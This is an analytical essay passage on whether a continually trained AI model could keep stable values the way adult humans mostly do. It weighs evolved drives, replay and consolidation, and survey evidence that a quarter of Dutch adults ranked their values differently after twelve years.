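Human stability shows that a system can learn for decades and keep most of its values, but it gives reason to expect the same of a continually trained model only if the model shares the causes. Engineers can hope to copy the mechanism if people's values last mainly because of consolidation and replay. But if those values last mainly because people choose their surroundings and keep the same feelings, a model trained on customers' tasks would lack the main causes of that stability.

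According to a summary of *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that the cortex largely learns from scratch, while evolved mechanisms deep in the brain are the ultimate source of all human motives, including kindness. On this account, a person's values stay stable partly because the source of reward stays the same for life. A model's developer sets its reward and can change it when product plans change.

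Shared drives cannot fully explain why values stay stable, though. People with much the same inborn drives rank tradition, achievement and independence very differently, and tend to keep those rankings, so something they learned must also last. A model might therefore be able to hold learned values without human feelings, but no experiment has separated the contributions of drives, surroundings and memory in people. Replay in brains resembles replay in networks, but this resemblance does not establish how well replay alone would protect learned values.

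Adult values also do not stay stable in everyone. A quarter of the Dutch respondents ranked their values quite differently after twelve years, though noisy answers account for some of that. In a population, these people change in different directions while most others stay much the same. A company that serves millions of people with one continually trained model depends on how that single model changes. A model as stable as a typical adult might be acceptable, but the company could not know in advance whether its model would instead change as much as some of those respondents did.
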